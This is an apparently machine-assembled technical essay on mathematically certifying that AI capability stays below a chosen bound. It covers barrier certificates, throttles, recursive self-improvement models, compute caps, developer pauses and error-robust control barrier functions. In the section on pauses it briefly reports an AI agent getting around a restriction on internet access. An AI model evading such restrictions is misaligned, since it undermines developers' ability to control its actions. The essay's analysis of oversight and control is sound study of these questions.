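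Delay and disturbances together determine how narrow the band can be. Suppose disturbances can push capability up or down by as much as 1 point a month and the developer's response takes three months. Over those three months, disturbances can move capability as much as 3 points above or below where the developer's earlier orders would have taken it, so the band must be at least 6 points wide. With a minimum of 155 and a bound of 160, no state is viable, even though the developer could hold capability at 157 forever if there were no disturbances.

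A developer that starts below the minimum has to reach the band without overshooting it. Aubin et al. call the set of states from which this is possible in finite time the capture basin of the band. In the earlier example of releases that each add 15%, the developer jumps from 152 to 175 and misses the band from 155 to 160. If it had started at 103 instead of 100, it would have reached 157 with its third release and could have stopped there.

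## The 2025 proposal for AI capability: what it proves and what it leaves out

Every certificate described so far needs a growth equation and a throttle. Jafari and colleagues propose both, using quantities that a data centre operator can record. They promise a proof that capability stays at or below Ī, but their theorems address whether capability becomes infinite in finite time. Most of the theorems hold, though a few results are wrong, and the promised proof follows in a few lines from one of their inequalities.

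### Capability, effort and the ceiling on growth

The proposal defines capability by how far losses have fallen on a fixed set of benchmarks. Each benchmark has a weight w, the weights add up to 1, and L_ref is the loss on a chosen reference date. The assumed floors cancel out of the definition, which leaves

I(t) = Σ w · ln(L_ref / L(t)).

With two equally weighted benchmarks, halving one loss gives I = 0.35, and halving both gives 0.69. The values 100 and 160 in the running model are on a different scale, since a gain of only 10 units in I would require losses 22,000 times smaller. Capability measured by I stays finite unless a loss falls to exactly zero, though its growth rate could still become infinite.

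The growth equation multiplies two factors:

dI/dt = Φ(I) · Ψ(Z), where Z is roughly C^α · D^β · η(I)^γ.

The effective effort Z combines compute C, data D, algorithmic efficiency η and energy, which has its own exponent. Ψ is roughly proportional to Z, and Φ converts effort into capability. Capital is another state variable and pays for the other resources.

If Φ grows like I^q, η like I^ξ and compute like I^v, the growth rate of capability is proportional to I^p, where p is q + γξ + αv plus similar terms for data and energy. With q = 0.5, γ = 0.5, ξ = 0.4 and fixed resources, p is 0.7. If compute instead rises in proportion to capability and α = 0.4, p becomes 1.1, which is enough for blow-up. According to the abstract, blow-up requires α + γ > 1, but in this example α + γ is 0.9, so the abstract and the body of the paper disagree.

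The controller reads facility power, temperature, bandwidth, compute throughput and benchmark capability at regular intervals. It can adjust six settings:

- a cap on power
- a throttle on jobs
- the batch size
- the learning rate
- a cap on incoming data
- an evaluation gate

Each setting has a minimum, a maximum and a limit on how fast it can change. The section on control has no equation for how the job throttle or the evaluation gate affects growth.

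Power and bandwidth do have an equation, because they set a ceiling:

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) · φ(t).

Here φ is the lowest of three limits on how many bits the data centre can process, multiplied by the most capability that one bit can add. The limits come from memory bandwidth, input/output bandwidth and Landauer's principle, a law of thermodynamics under which erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin.

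As written, this formula makes the power cap almost useless. For a data centre with 100 megawatts of usable power and 100,000 chips that each read memory at 8 terabytes a second, the power limit is 3.5 × 10²⁸ bits a second and the memory limit is 6.4 × 10¹⁸. The memory limit is lower, so a power cap would start to reduce φ only below about 0.02 watts. Real chips slow down long before that, because they use far more energy per operation than Landauer's minimum. A certificate based on a power cap therefore needs a measured ratio of compute to power. Jafari and colleagues include such a ratio elsewhere as a constant, but give no value for it.

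### The Osgood condition

If growth depends only on capability, so that dI/dt = F(I), the travel-time integral used earlier at the bound also gives the time needed to reach infinity:

T = ∫ ds / F(s), taken from I(0) to ∞.

*Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (2026) gives the resulting test. Capability blows up in finite time if this integral is finite, and stays finite at every date if the integral diverges.

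Jafari and colleagues call the infinite case the Osgood condition, while *The Osgood condition for stochastic partial differential equations* (2019) uses the name for the finite case. Osgood's own condition, from 1898, was for uniqueness and concerned neither case. According to *Sharp uniqueness conditions for one-dimensional, autonomous ordinary differential equations* (2018), he integrated 1/F near a single point to show that an equation has only one solution there. The travel-time test does much the same at the bound.

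Two power laws show how the test works. Both start at I = 100 with growth of 10 points a month.

- For p = 0.5, dI/dt = √I. The integral of 1/√s is 2√s, which has no upper limit, so capability stays finite at every date. The solution is (10 + t/2)², which reaches 400 after 20 months.
- For p = 1.5, dI/dt = 0.01 · I^1.5. The integral is 20, so capability becomes infinite at month 20. The solution is 100/(1 − t/20)², which is already 400 at month 10 and 40,000 at month 19.

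Both pass the bound of 160, the first after 5.3 months and the second after 4.2.

When p is constant, the dividing line is p = 1, but a varying exponent can stay above 1 without causing blow-up. If dI/dt = 0.0217 · I · ln I, growth again starts at 10 points a month. The local exponent is 1 + 1/ln I, which starts at 1.22 and never falls to 1. The integral of 1/(I ln I) up to infinity is still infinite, so capability is finite at every date, although it reaches about 23 million after five years.

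Theorems 2 and 3 extend the test to growth that also depends on time. Dividing the ceiling by Φ(I) and integrating gives

∫ ds / Φ(s) from I(0) to I(t) ≤ ∫ φ(τ) dτ from 0 to t.

If the right side is finite at every date and Φ satisfies the Osgood condition, I(t) must be finite, because an infinite I(t) would make the left side infinite. Theorem 2 requires the multiplier φ to be bounded over every finite period, while Theorem 3 requires only that its total over the period be finite.

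Theorem 3 does not stop the growth rate from becoming infinite. For example, let Φ = 1 and φ = 1/(2√(25 − t)). The integral of φ over 25 months is 5, so capability rises by only 5 points, but its growth rate becomes infinite at month 25. A constant upper limit on φ rules this out.

Theorem 1 covers the opposite case, assuming that dI/dt ≥ a · I^p, with p > 1, whenever capability is above some threshold I₁, and concluding that capability blows up. This is correct if capability starts at or above I₁, but if it starts lower, it may never reach I₁. For example, a system that stays at 100 forever meets the premise with I₁ = 200, since the premise restricts nothing below 200. The theorem's formula also gives an impossible date for such starting points. With a = 0.001, p = 2, I(0) = 100 and I₁ = 200, it puts blow-up no later than month −5. The correct latest time for blow-up is the time taken to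 reach I₁ plus I₁^(1−p) / (a(p − 1)), which here is 5 months after capability reaches 200.

### The promise and the text

Jafari and colleagues say in their introduction that they contribute barrier certificates and viability constraints that make the sets I ≤ Ī forward invariant, and in their conclusion that they constructed barrier certificates and throttling policies. But Ī does not appear in any of their five theorems. In the version of 8 November 2025, they end the section on control by listing barrier certificates, the sampled-data quadratic program, throttling, optimal control and robustness as design details "omitted here for brevity". They also list case studies of capped power and limited data in the conclusion, but they work through only one case, the build-up of compute.

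Theorem 5, the only theorem in the control section, assumes that some policy keeps dI/dt at or below a(I), where a satisfies the Osgood condition, and concludes that capability does not blow up in finite time. The theorem is correct, but its assumption holds even for the running model at full speed, where a(I) = 0.1 · I and capability passes 160 after 4.7 months.

A second sentence of the theorem comes closer to the promise, stating that I is bounded whenever a has a finite upper limit. This fails for a(I) = 1, because the limit restricts only how fast capability grows. Capability can then grow by one point a month forever, passing 160 after 60 months and every higher bound later. The same sentence concludes that the whole solution exists at every date, but nothing in the theorem prevents capital or compute from becoming infinite in finite time.

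Most of the difficulty lies in the details the proposal leaves out. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists feasible controls and consistent timing among the conditions for forward invariance. For comparison, *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* does supply a sampled-data filter. Its designers calculate a range of permitted rates γ before the robot runs. The certificate sets the lower end, and the time between readings sets the upper end. With a safety margin added at each reading, the filter protects the whole interval between readings if the quadratic program has a solution.

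*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), another survey, says that a paper, apparently the one by Jafari and colleagues, gives conditions under which physical limits rule out finite-time escalation. This accurately describes Theorem 3, which is a much weaker claim than forward invariance.

### A "nonsingular" case that blows up

In the case study, capital K grows in proportion to K^ζ with ζ > 1, so it becomes infinite at a finite date T. Compute follows capital, and capability grows at least as fast as a(t) · Φ(I), where a(t) rises without limit as t approaches T. Jafari and colleagues state that the integral of a(t) up to T is infinite. They conclude in Result A1 that capability blows up by T if p > 1. In Result A2, they classify the case p ≤ 1 as nonsingular, with capability growing faster than any exponential but not blowing up.

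Result A2 is false. Take Φ(I) = I, so that p = 1, and a(t) = 1/(T − t), which fits the premises when ζ = 2 and growth is proportional to compute. With T = 24 months and I(0) = 100, the solution is

I(t) = 100 · 24 / (24 − t).

Capability passes 160 at month 9, reaches 200 at month 12 and 2,400 at month 23, and is infinite at month 24.

Other values of p up to 1 give the same result. *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations* (2010) solves equations of this form by setting the integral of 1/Φ from I(0) to I(t) equal to the total of a up to time t. If that total becomes infinite at T, the integral of 1/Φ does too, which is possible only if I(t) becomes infinite. This happens even with Φ = 1, because capability then equals its starting value plus the total of a.

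The argument for Result A2 is that the Bihari–LaSalle inequality, the integral inequality behind Theorem 2, cannot force blow-up. This is true for any system, because the inequality gives only upper limits on growth. The inequality can exclude blow-up only if the total of a is finite, but in the case study it is not.

Growth can outpace every exponential and still remain finite at every time, as the I · ln I example shows, and Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a class of such growth rates. The case study could produce this kind of growth with a different assumption about capital. Theorem 4 holds that a limit on borrowing, together with rising costs, keeps capital from growing faster than exponentially. Under those conditions, a(t) is bounded over every finite period, and Theorem 2 excludes blow-up for p ≤ 1. However, the case study assumes capital growth that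 Theorem 4 would exclude.

### Estimating the exponent

An operator who wants to apply these results has to know whether p is above 1. Jafari and colleagues define the local exponent, or elasticity, as

p(t) = d log(dI/dt) / d log I,

which is the percentage change in the growth rate when capability rises by 1%. They estimate it as the slope of a line through recent readings of the two logarithms.

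The 2025 proposal states all its results for any choice of units and zero point, but the elasticity p depends on the zero point, though not on the units. The running model has p = 1 at every date. Adding 100 to every capability value changes nothing in the world, but it raises p to 2 at the start, while subtracting 50 lowers it to 0.5. The shift matters less as capability grows, but an operator has only finite readings. If the log-loss on one benchmark falls at a steady rate while the fall on another grows exponentially, p can also be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on how much weight each benchmark receives.

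The standard scale sets capability to zero on the reference date, where log I is undefined. This can hide a blow-up. For example, under the law dI/dt = 0.001 · I², I starts at 100 and becomes infinite at month 10. If the starting value is treated as zero, capability becomes J = I − 100, and its elasticity is 2J/(J + 100). The elasticity is close to 0 in the first weeks and reaches 0.75 at month 3.75, when I passes the bound of 160. It rises above 1 only after month 5. Until then, even a perfect measurement of p would suggest that the system is safe.

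Real measurements are noisy, and noise makes the proposed test easier to pass when it should make it harder. The test rejects its null hypothesis, p ≤ 1, at the 5% level only if the estimate exceeds 1 by more than 1.645 standard errors. Failure to reject, together with a ceiling on growth for which Φ satisfies the Osgood condition, "certifies nonsingularity". Noisier data increase the standard error, so an operator who measures badly is more likely to pass. Jafari and colleagues nevertheless describe their tests as conservative and as failing safe when the evidence is ambiguous.

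Their own formula for the sample size shows how weak the test is. To detect an exponent of 1 + δ, the number of effectively independent readings must be about

m = (z₁ + z₂)² · σ² / (δ² · τ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the logarithm of growth and τ the spread of log I over the period. For a 5% test with an 80% chance of detection, z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 0.842. The table takes σ = 0.5 and τ = 0.3. The blow-up dates are for power laws that start at I = 100 with growth of 10 points a month.

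| True exponent p | Blow-up after | Chance that 24 readings fail to reject p ≤ 1 | Readings needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 100 months | 91% | about 1,700 |
| 1.25 | 40 months | 82% | about 275 |
| 1.5 | 20 months | 57% | about 70 |
| 2 | 10 months | 10% | about 18 |

Collecting 1,700 readings at one a month would take more than 140 years. Taking readings more often would shorten this, but less than proportionally, because successive readings are correlated and the formula applies only to independent ones.

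The operator could correct the direction of the test by reversing the burden of proof: assume p > 1, and certify only if the upper end of the confidence interval for p lies below 1. Another passage of the paper uses almost the same rule, requiring an upper estimate of p to stay at or below 1 with a margin for error. But exponential growth, where p is exactly 1, would almost never pass this test, even though it cannot blow up in finite time.

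The elasticity test also adds nothing to the proof, because the ceiling and the Osgood condition are sufficient by Theorem 3. The certificate therefore depends on whether the ceiling is a true upper bound. Jafari and colleagues estimate Φ by regression, which fits the average of the readings rather than their upper limit. With σ = 0.5, about one reading in six would exceed the fitted curve by 65% or more. Their final decision rule also divides Φ by φ, although they note elsewhere that any such division is a misprint for multiplication. Taken literally, the rule would permit faster growth in a data centre with less bandwidth.

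### A certificate for the bound

After these corrections, Theorems 2 and 3 still exclude an infinite capability, and so does the first part of Theorem 5. The inequality behind them can do more if the integral stops at Ī instead of infinity. Define the remaining distance to the bound as

W(I) = ∫ ds / Φ(s), taken from I to Ī.

W is zero at the bound and negative above it. Capability cannot pass Ī until the total of φ exceeds W(I(0)). In the running model Φ(I) = I, so W(100) is ln 1.6, or 0.47. At φ = 0.1 a month, the total reaches this value after 4.7 months, as before.

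Now suppose that the operator commits to a schedule for φ whose total over all time is finite. Let S be the part of that total still to come. Then

B = S − W(I)

is a barrier certificate whenever S ≤ W(I) at the start:

1. B is zero or negative at the starting state, by assumption.
2. B is positive at every state with I > Ī, because W is negative there and S is never negative.
3. B never increases, because S falls at the rate φ while W falls at the rate F/Φ, which is at most φ.

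S corresponds to the exhaustible resource in the earlier certificate I + R − Ī. For example, if φ decays as 0.1 · e^(−0.25t) a month, its total over all time is 0.4. This is less than 0.47, so capability never exceeds 149.2.

The certificate does not require the Osgood condition. For example, Φ(I) = I² fails the condition, and capability would become infinite if φ were constant. But W(100) is 0.00375, so any schedule φ with a smaller total keeps capability below 160. The Osgood condition depends only on how Φ behaves at arbitrarily high capability, where nobody has data. The certificate requires knowing Φ only between today's capability and Ī. That still means extrapolating beyond the data, but only by 60 points.

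An operator that prefers to react to readings can use a second certificate, which includes the limit on how fast the settings change. Let m be the present cap on φ, and let r be the fastest rate at which the operator can lower it. Reducing m to zero at that rate uses up another m²/(2r) of the distance to the bound. The certificate is

B = m²/(2r) − W(I).

The policy keeps m constant while B is negative. When B reaches zero, the operator lowers m at the full rate until growth stops. During the reduction, the first term falls at the rate m and W falls at a rate of at most m, so B cannot increase. B would be positive at any state above Ī, so capability never exceeds Ī.

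With m = 0.1 a month and r = 0.02 a month each month, the reduction takes five months and reduces the distance W by 0.25. It must begin at I = 124.6, where W is 0.25, and it ends with capability at 160 and no growth. If the operator takes readings only monthly, W can fall by another 0.1 between readings. The operator must then begin at the first reading above 112.8, which comes after two months in the running model at full speed.

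Both certificates require the ceiling to cover every source of growth, including better scaffolds and algorithms that staff develop without the data centre. The second also requires m to reach zero. Jafari and colleagues allow each setting to have a minimum, and if φ is still above zero at those minimums, the ceiling permits capability to eventually pass 160.

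## How well the growth equation and the throttle are known

The certificates for capability work only if somebody knows an envelope on F (an upper limit that growth never exceeds) and has a throttle that can bring growth to zero. The envelope could come from a theory of how AI speeds up AI research, or from measurements of past growth. Theories published in 2026 show which quantities F depends on, but don't determine most of the numbers.

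### Feedback above and below the threshold

AI systems already do part of the research behind their successors. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes this feedback with three quantities:

- The recursive gain g is the proportional rise in research productivity from one more unit of capability. It counts only improvements that survive testing and reach the next system.
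- The frontier hardness σ is the proportional fall in productivity per unit of capability, as the remaining improvements become harder to find.
- The delay τ is the time before an improvement returns as faster research.

He measures capability x on a logarithmic scale, by how far the cost of a fixed set of tasks has fallen. If g and σ are constant, his growth equation is

dx/dt = r · e^(g · x(t − τ) − σ · x(t)),

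where r sets the overall pace of research. The threshold is R = g/σ = 1. With g = 3 and σ = 2, for example, an extra 0.01 of capability raises productivity by 3% through feedback and lowers it by 2% through hardness, so a small lead widens. With g = 1 the lead shrinks. The pace r does not affect R, so fast growth does not show that R exceeds 1, and slow growth does not show the opposite.

Growth below the threshold still crosses the bound. Without a delay, and starting from x = 0, the equation with R < 1 gives

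x(t) = ln(1 + (σ − g) · r · t) / (σ − g),

which keeps slowing down but passes every level. In his simulations Burtsev adds a ceiling at x = 1. He lets 0.5 stand for AI with broad competence and 0.8 for something much stronger.

| Recursive gain if every improvement gets through | R above 1 at some point | Passes 0.5 after | Passes 0.8 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 24 years | 96 years |
| 0.5 | no | 21.4 years | 74.1 years |
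| 3 | yes | 12.9 years | 24.7 years |
| 6 | yes | 8.4 years | 11.1 years |
| 15 | yes | 4.5 years | 4.95 years |

Burtsev chose r so that capability without feedback reaches 0.5 in 2050, roughly in line with expert surveys. No data yet determine the gain or the hardness, so the rows are not forecasts. A bound of 0.5 fails in every row. Feedback mainly shortens the warning time between the two levels, from 72 years to about five months.

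Because of the delay τ, a small lead can never grow faster than ln R/τ a year, however much a developer spends. With R = 2 and a delay of six months, the lead can double no faster than every six months. This limit would help to build an envelope if R had a known maximum, but a breakthrough that opens up new improvements lowers the hardness and immediately raises R.

### One throttle in a network

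Developers also learn from each other. For two identical developers, the network's ratio is what each gains from its own capability plus what it gains from the other's, with both terms divided by the hardness. If the terms are 0.7 and 0.5 after division, each developer alone is below the threshold, but the pair is above it at 1.2. For any number of developers, Burtsev arranges the ratios in a matrix and takes its spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue.

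If one of the two stops completely, the other has a ratio of 0.7 and keeps growing more slowly, but it can still pass 160. With five developers that each gain 0.125 from each of the other four, the network's ratio again starts at 1.2, and it falls only to 1.075 if one stops.

In another of Burtsev's simulations, three developers that are each below the threshold share improvements freely. They put in 20% less effort than three more secretive laboratories, yet one of them reaches 0.8 after 12.6 years, while the first of the laboratories takes 16.5. The parameters are again illustrative, but whatever their values, a certificate for the frontier needs a state that includes every developer and the flow of ideas between them.

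### The time each round of improvement takes

Equations such as dI/dt = 0.001 · I² assume that capability feeds back on itself instantly, but somebody, or some AI system, has to design, train and test each improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Oxford researcher Toby Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time. He proves that, if improvement comes in rounds, capability becomes infinite at a finite date only if generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period, and the gains add up without limit. For example, if the first round takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into four years.

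If generation times have a positive minimum, blow-up is impossible even without the Osgood condition. Ord considers such a minimum very likely. An agent can rewrite its own scaffold in seconds, but this changes only a small part of the system. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades.

A minimum generation time does not keep capability below 160. With rounds of one month, the law above takes capability from 100 to 110, 122, 137, 156 and then 180. Capability passes the bound at month 5 instead of month 3.75, and reaches 613 in month 10, when the continuous version becomes infinite. Shorter rounds also make capability cross the bound sooner. In the earlier example, where each release adds 15%, the fourth release exceeds the bound, which takes sixteen months if releases come every four months but only four if they come every month.

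With a delay, the state must also include past capability. Ord writes the delayed equation as dA/dt = f(A(t − T)), where A is capability and T the generation time. If dA/dt = 0.1 · A(t − 3), with t in months, two developers that both stand at 120 today can grow by different amounts. Suppose one has climbed steadily from 110 over the last three months, while the other stayed at 90 until yesterday. Over the next three months the first gains 34.5 points and the second 27. A throttle that stops only new projects doesn't prevent these gains, so the first developer still reaches 154.5. A certificate that used only today's capability would treat the two developers alike.

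One advantage of the delay is that, in this model, nothing a developer achieves today can affect growth for three months, so somebody who knew f and the recent history could calculate growth over that period exactly. Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times, which would at least supply T.

### Whether the feedback now sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the strength of the feedback from data. They ask whether progress would accelerate even if staff and compute stayed fixed. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

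1. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Both quantities roughly triple each year, so this number is about 1.
2. The proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Almost no direct evidence exists for this.
3. The number of index points gained when effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). This is about 6.5.

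One index point would therefore have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That comes to 9% a point, well below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. They add that the effect of each point is probably increasing.

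The conclusion is sensitive to the first number. In one estimate they list, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, which is below the engineers' 9%.

However, the tenfold estimate fits the index poorly. Training compute has grown four to five times a year, which adds 9 to 10 points a year at 6.5 points per factor of e. Tenfold algorithmic progress would add another 15, for a total of about 25. Epoch AI measures 14 to 15. Threefold progress would give a closer total of 16 to 18. Research effort may also be growing faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

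This question matters less for a chosen bound than for an intelligence explosion. Below the threshold, efficiency still grows with fixed inputs, though at a falling percentage rate. Inputs also grow, because better AI brings in revenue that pays for more compute.

### What past growth says about F

The measured growth rate depends on the period. METR (2026) gives three doubling times for the time horizon. The table applies each to the running model's range, from 100 to 160. The last column uses the second certificate from the previous section, with a throttle that can lower the growth rate's ceiling by 0.02 per month each month.

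| Data since | Doubling time | Growth a month | From 100 to 160 | Slowing must begin at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 10.8% | 4.4 months | 120 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 16.1% | 2.9 months | 84 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 23.7% | 2.0 months | 39 |

If either of the two faster estimates is right, a developer at 100 is already too late to stay below the bound. The fastest rate is only 2.2 times the slowest, but the distance needed to slow down grows with the square of the rate.

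All three rates are averages of past growth, and none is an upper limit. They also mix easy and hard stretches of the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A rate fitted to the easy stretch may overstate later growth.

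Epoch AI's index looks steadier, with estimates of 14 and 15 points a year since 2024. At those rates, capability 10 points below the bound would reach it in eight to nine months. But Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so an upper bound on growth set at the earlier rate would have been too low by almost a factor of two.

AI progress may be accelerating again. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and published its conclusions on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and is confident that faster growth in compute is not the cause.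 Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

The headroom a developer needs below a bound varies widely across that range. Suppose the earlier pace was 14 index points a year, and that cuts take three months to work and then reduce the pace by 0.1 points per month every month. The braking formula then gives a required headroom of 16 points at 1.3 times the old pace, 34 at twice and 72 at three times.

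Forecasts have not provided an envelope either. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's range starts at 1.3.

Other evidence points to slower growth. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's internal data that the length of real research tasks its systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR's own update of 20 November was mixed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds these capabilities harder to measure. The systems did worse on tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows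 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by AI systems were useful.

Slow growth on messy tasks could justify a lower envelope only if the developer defined I by those tasks from the start. If I measures tidy tasks, the envelope has to cover the fast growth on those. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will accelerate in the narrow skills useful for improving algorithms before it accelerates in others. A bound on a broad index could then hold for a while even as the skills that drive F grew much faster.

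### A fixed compute cap does not fix capability

Compute is the most obvious throttle, because chips and power are easier to count than ideas. But if algorithms improve, the same compute produces a more capable system each year. The table applies a range of rates of algorithmic improvement to a compute cap that stays constant for two years. The rates are estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, except for the sixfold rate, which is an intermediate value.

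| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute after two years | Points gained on the Epoch index |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (pretraining, small scale) | 2.3× | 5 |
| 2.5× (pretraining, frontier scale) | 6.3× | 12 |
| 3× (pretraining) | 9× | 14 |
| 3.5× (whole development process) | 12× | 16 |
| 6× (intermediate value) | 36× | 23 |
| 10× (whole development process) | 100× | 30 |

To hold effective compute constant, the authorities would have to cut the cap every year to a third of its previous value if the rate is threefold, or to a tenth if it is tenfold. If they did not know the rate, they would have to assume the highest credible one.

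These figures may overstate progress under a compute cap, because researchers made that progress while compute was growing. Many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) · T, where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, capability rises from 50 to 100 as A goes from 5 to 10, and further increases in A have no effect. If capability followed this formula, a constant cap on training compute would bound it.

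The evidence is against such an extreme case. The training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, so even a small, fixed training budget has achieved steadily more. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers facing a lasting cap would look for algorithms that suit it. Researchers have had little reason to do so while compute was growing.

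The cap also has to cover the right compute. By one estimate, only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments. A cap on the size of a single run would not limit the experiments, which are where better algorithms come from. A cap on all research compute would slow algorithmic progress too.

Existing laws use compute thresholds to decide which AI developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies above 10²⁶ operations and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Neither law forbids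 training above its threshold, so neither lowers u.

A fixed threshold also covers less over time. If the operations needed to train a given system fall threefold each year, a system that takes 10²⁶ today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, which is below the Californian threshold and just above the European one. If they fall tenfold each year, it would take 10²⁴, which is below both.

### Who has closed the throttle, and for how long

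In 2026 two AI developers paused some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models the company planned to deploy. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments and a halt to external cybersecurity evaluations. In September OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models after an agent got around a restriction on internet access.

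So one company can hold u = 0 for some activities for weeks. This is weaker than F = 0, because staff can keep improving algorithms, with help from existing models, while a training run is on hold. In the running model, a complete two-week stop moves the crossing from 4.7 months to 5.2. If the paused work accounts for half of growth, the delay is about one week.

Most of these pauses followed security incidents rather than measurements of capability. The closest thing to a bound was OpenAI's "critical" level for cyber capabilities. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the level, and two days later it began a restricted release. The level determined which safeguards OpenAI had to add, but it did not stop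 capability from rising further.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In the equations, Anthropic's throttle now depends on a rival's capability as well as its own. If the rival is close behind, u stays above zero at the bound, and the viability kernel is empty unless growth stops on its own. Rivals are usually close, as the near-tie between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025 showed.

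A commitment also needs a trigger that is detected in time. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from its November report that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. If outside experts discover a crossing only after it happens, a throttle tied to that threshold takes effect too late.

Coordination could remove the dependence on rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed independent evaluators inside each company, agreement between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Evaluators can improve the measurement of I, but they do not set u. On 29 September, six American technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors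 but has no legal force.

Ord also mentions a possible speed limit on the monthly increase in capability. This would not cap capability by itself, but if it applied to every developer, it would supply the growth envelope that past data cannot. If growth were held to 1.25 index points a month, the 11.6 points of headroom from the earlier braking example would be enough to stop in time. Regulators would have to enforce the limit before each training run.

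## Certifying a quantity that is measured with error

The filters described so far set the throttle from the exact headroom, but a developer has only a test result, and true capability may be higher. A filter that treats the test result as exact can keep that result below 160 while true capability passes 160.

### A filter that allows for error

Robots face the same problem when they estimate their position from camera images. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) address it in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*. They assume a known limit ε on the error and look for an input that satisfies the CBF inequality in every state that could have produced the reading. To make this easy to check, they subtract the worst effect of the error:

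dh/dt − ε · (K₀ + K₁ · |u|) ≥ −α(h),

where h and dh/dt come from the reading. K₁ limits how fast the terms multiplied by u can change from one state to another, and K₀ does the same for the other terms. If some input always satisfies this inequality, h is a measurement-robust CBF, and any Lipschitz policy that obeys the inequality keeps the true state in the permitted set.

Take capability in points on the Epoch index, with a bound of 160, full speed of 1.25 points a month at every level, and α(h) = 0.1h. Let M be the reading, and suppose that true capability exceeds M by at most ε. Then K₀ is 0.1, K₁ is 0, and the inequality becomes

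1.25 · u ≤ 0.1 · (160 − M − ε).

The filter therefore acts on Ī − M − ε. At a reading of 150, it allows growth of 1 point a month if ε is 0, 0.6 if ε is 4, and none if ε is 10. If ε is above 10, no throttle setting satisfies the inequality, because capability may already be above 160 and the throttle cannot lower it. Growth stops at a reading of 160 − ε even if that reading is exact, so the developer permanently gives up ε points of capability.

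In the running model, if true capability is above the reading, there is less headroom and capability grows faster, and both effects lower the highest acceptable throttle. At a reading of 140 with α(h) = 0.5h, an ε of 10 lowers it from 0.71 to 0.33.

The error limit may also change over time. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the CBF condition to h − ε and includes the rate at which ε changes. If ε rises by 0.2 points a month as tests go out of date, permitted growth falls by 0.2 points a month. The developer then loses headroom even if capability does not change, unless it can show that nothing has changed since an earlier, better measurement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that uncertainty in evaluation can weaken control even if capability does not increase.

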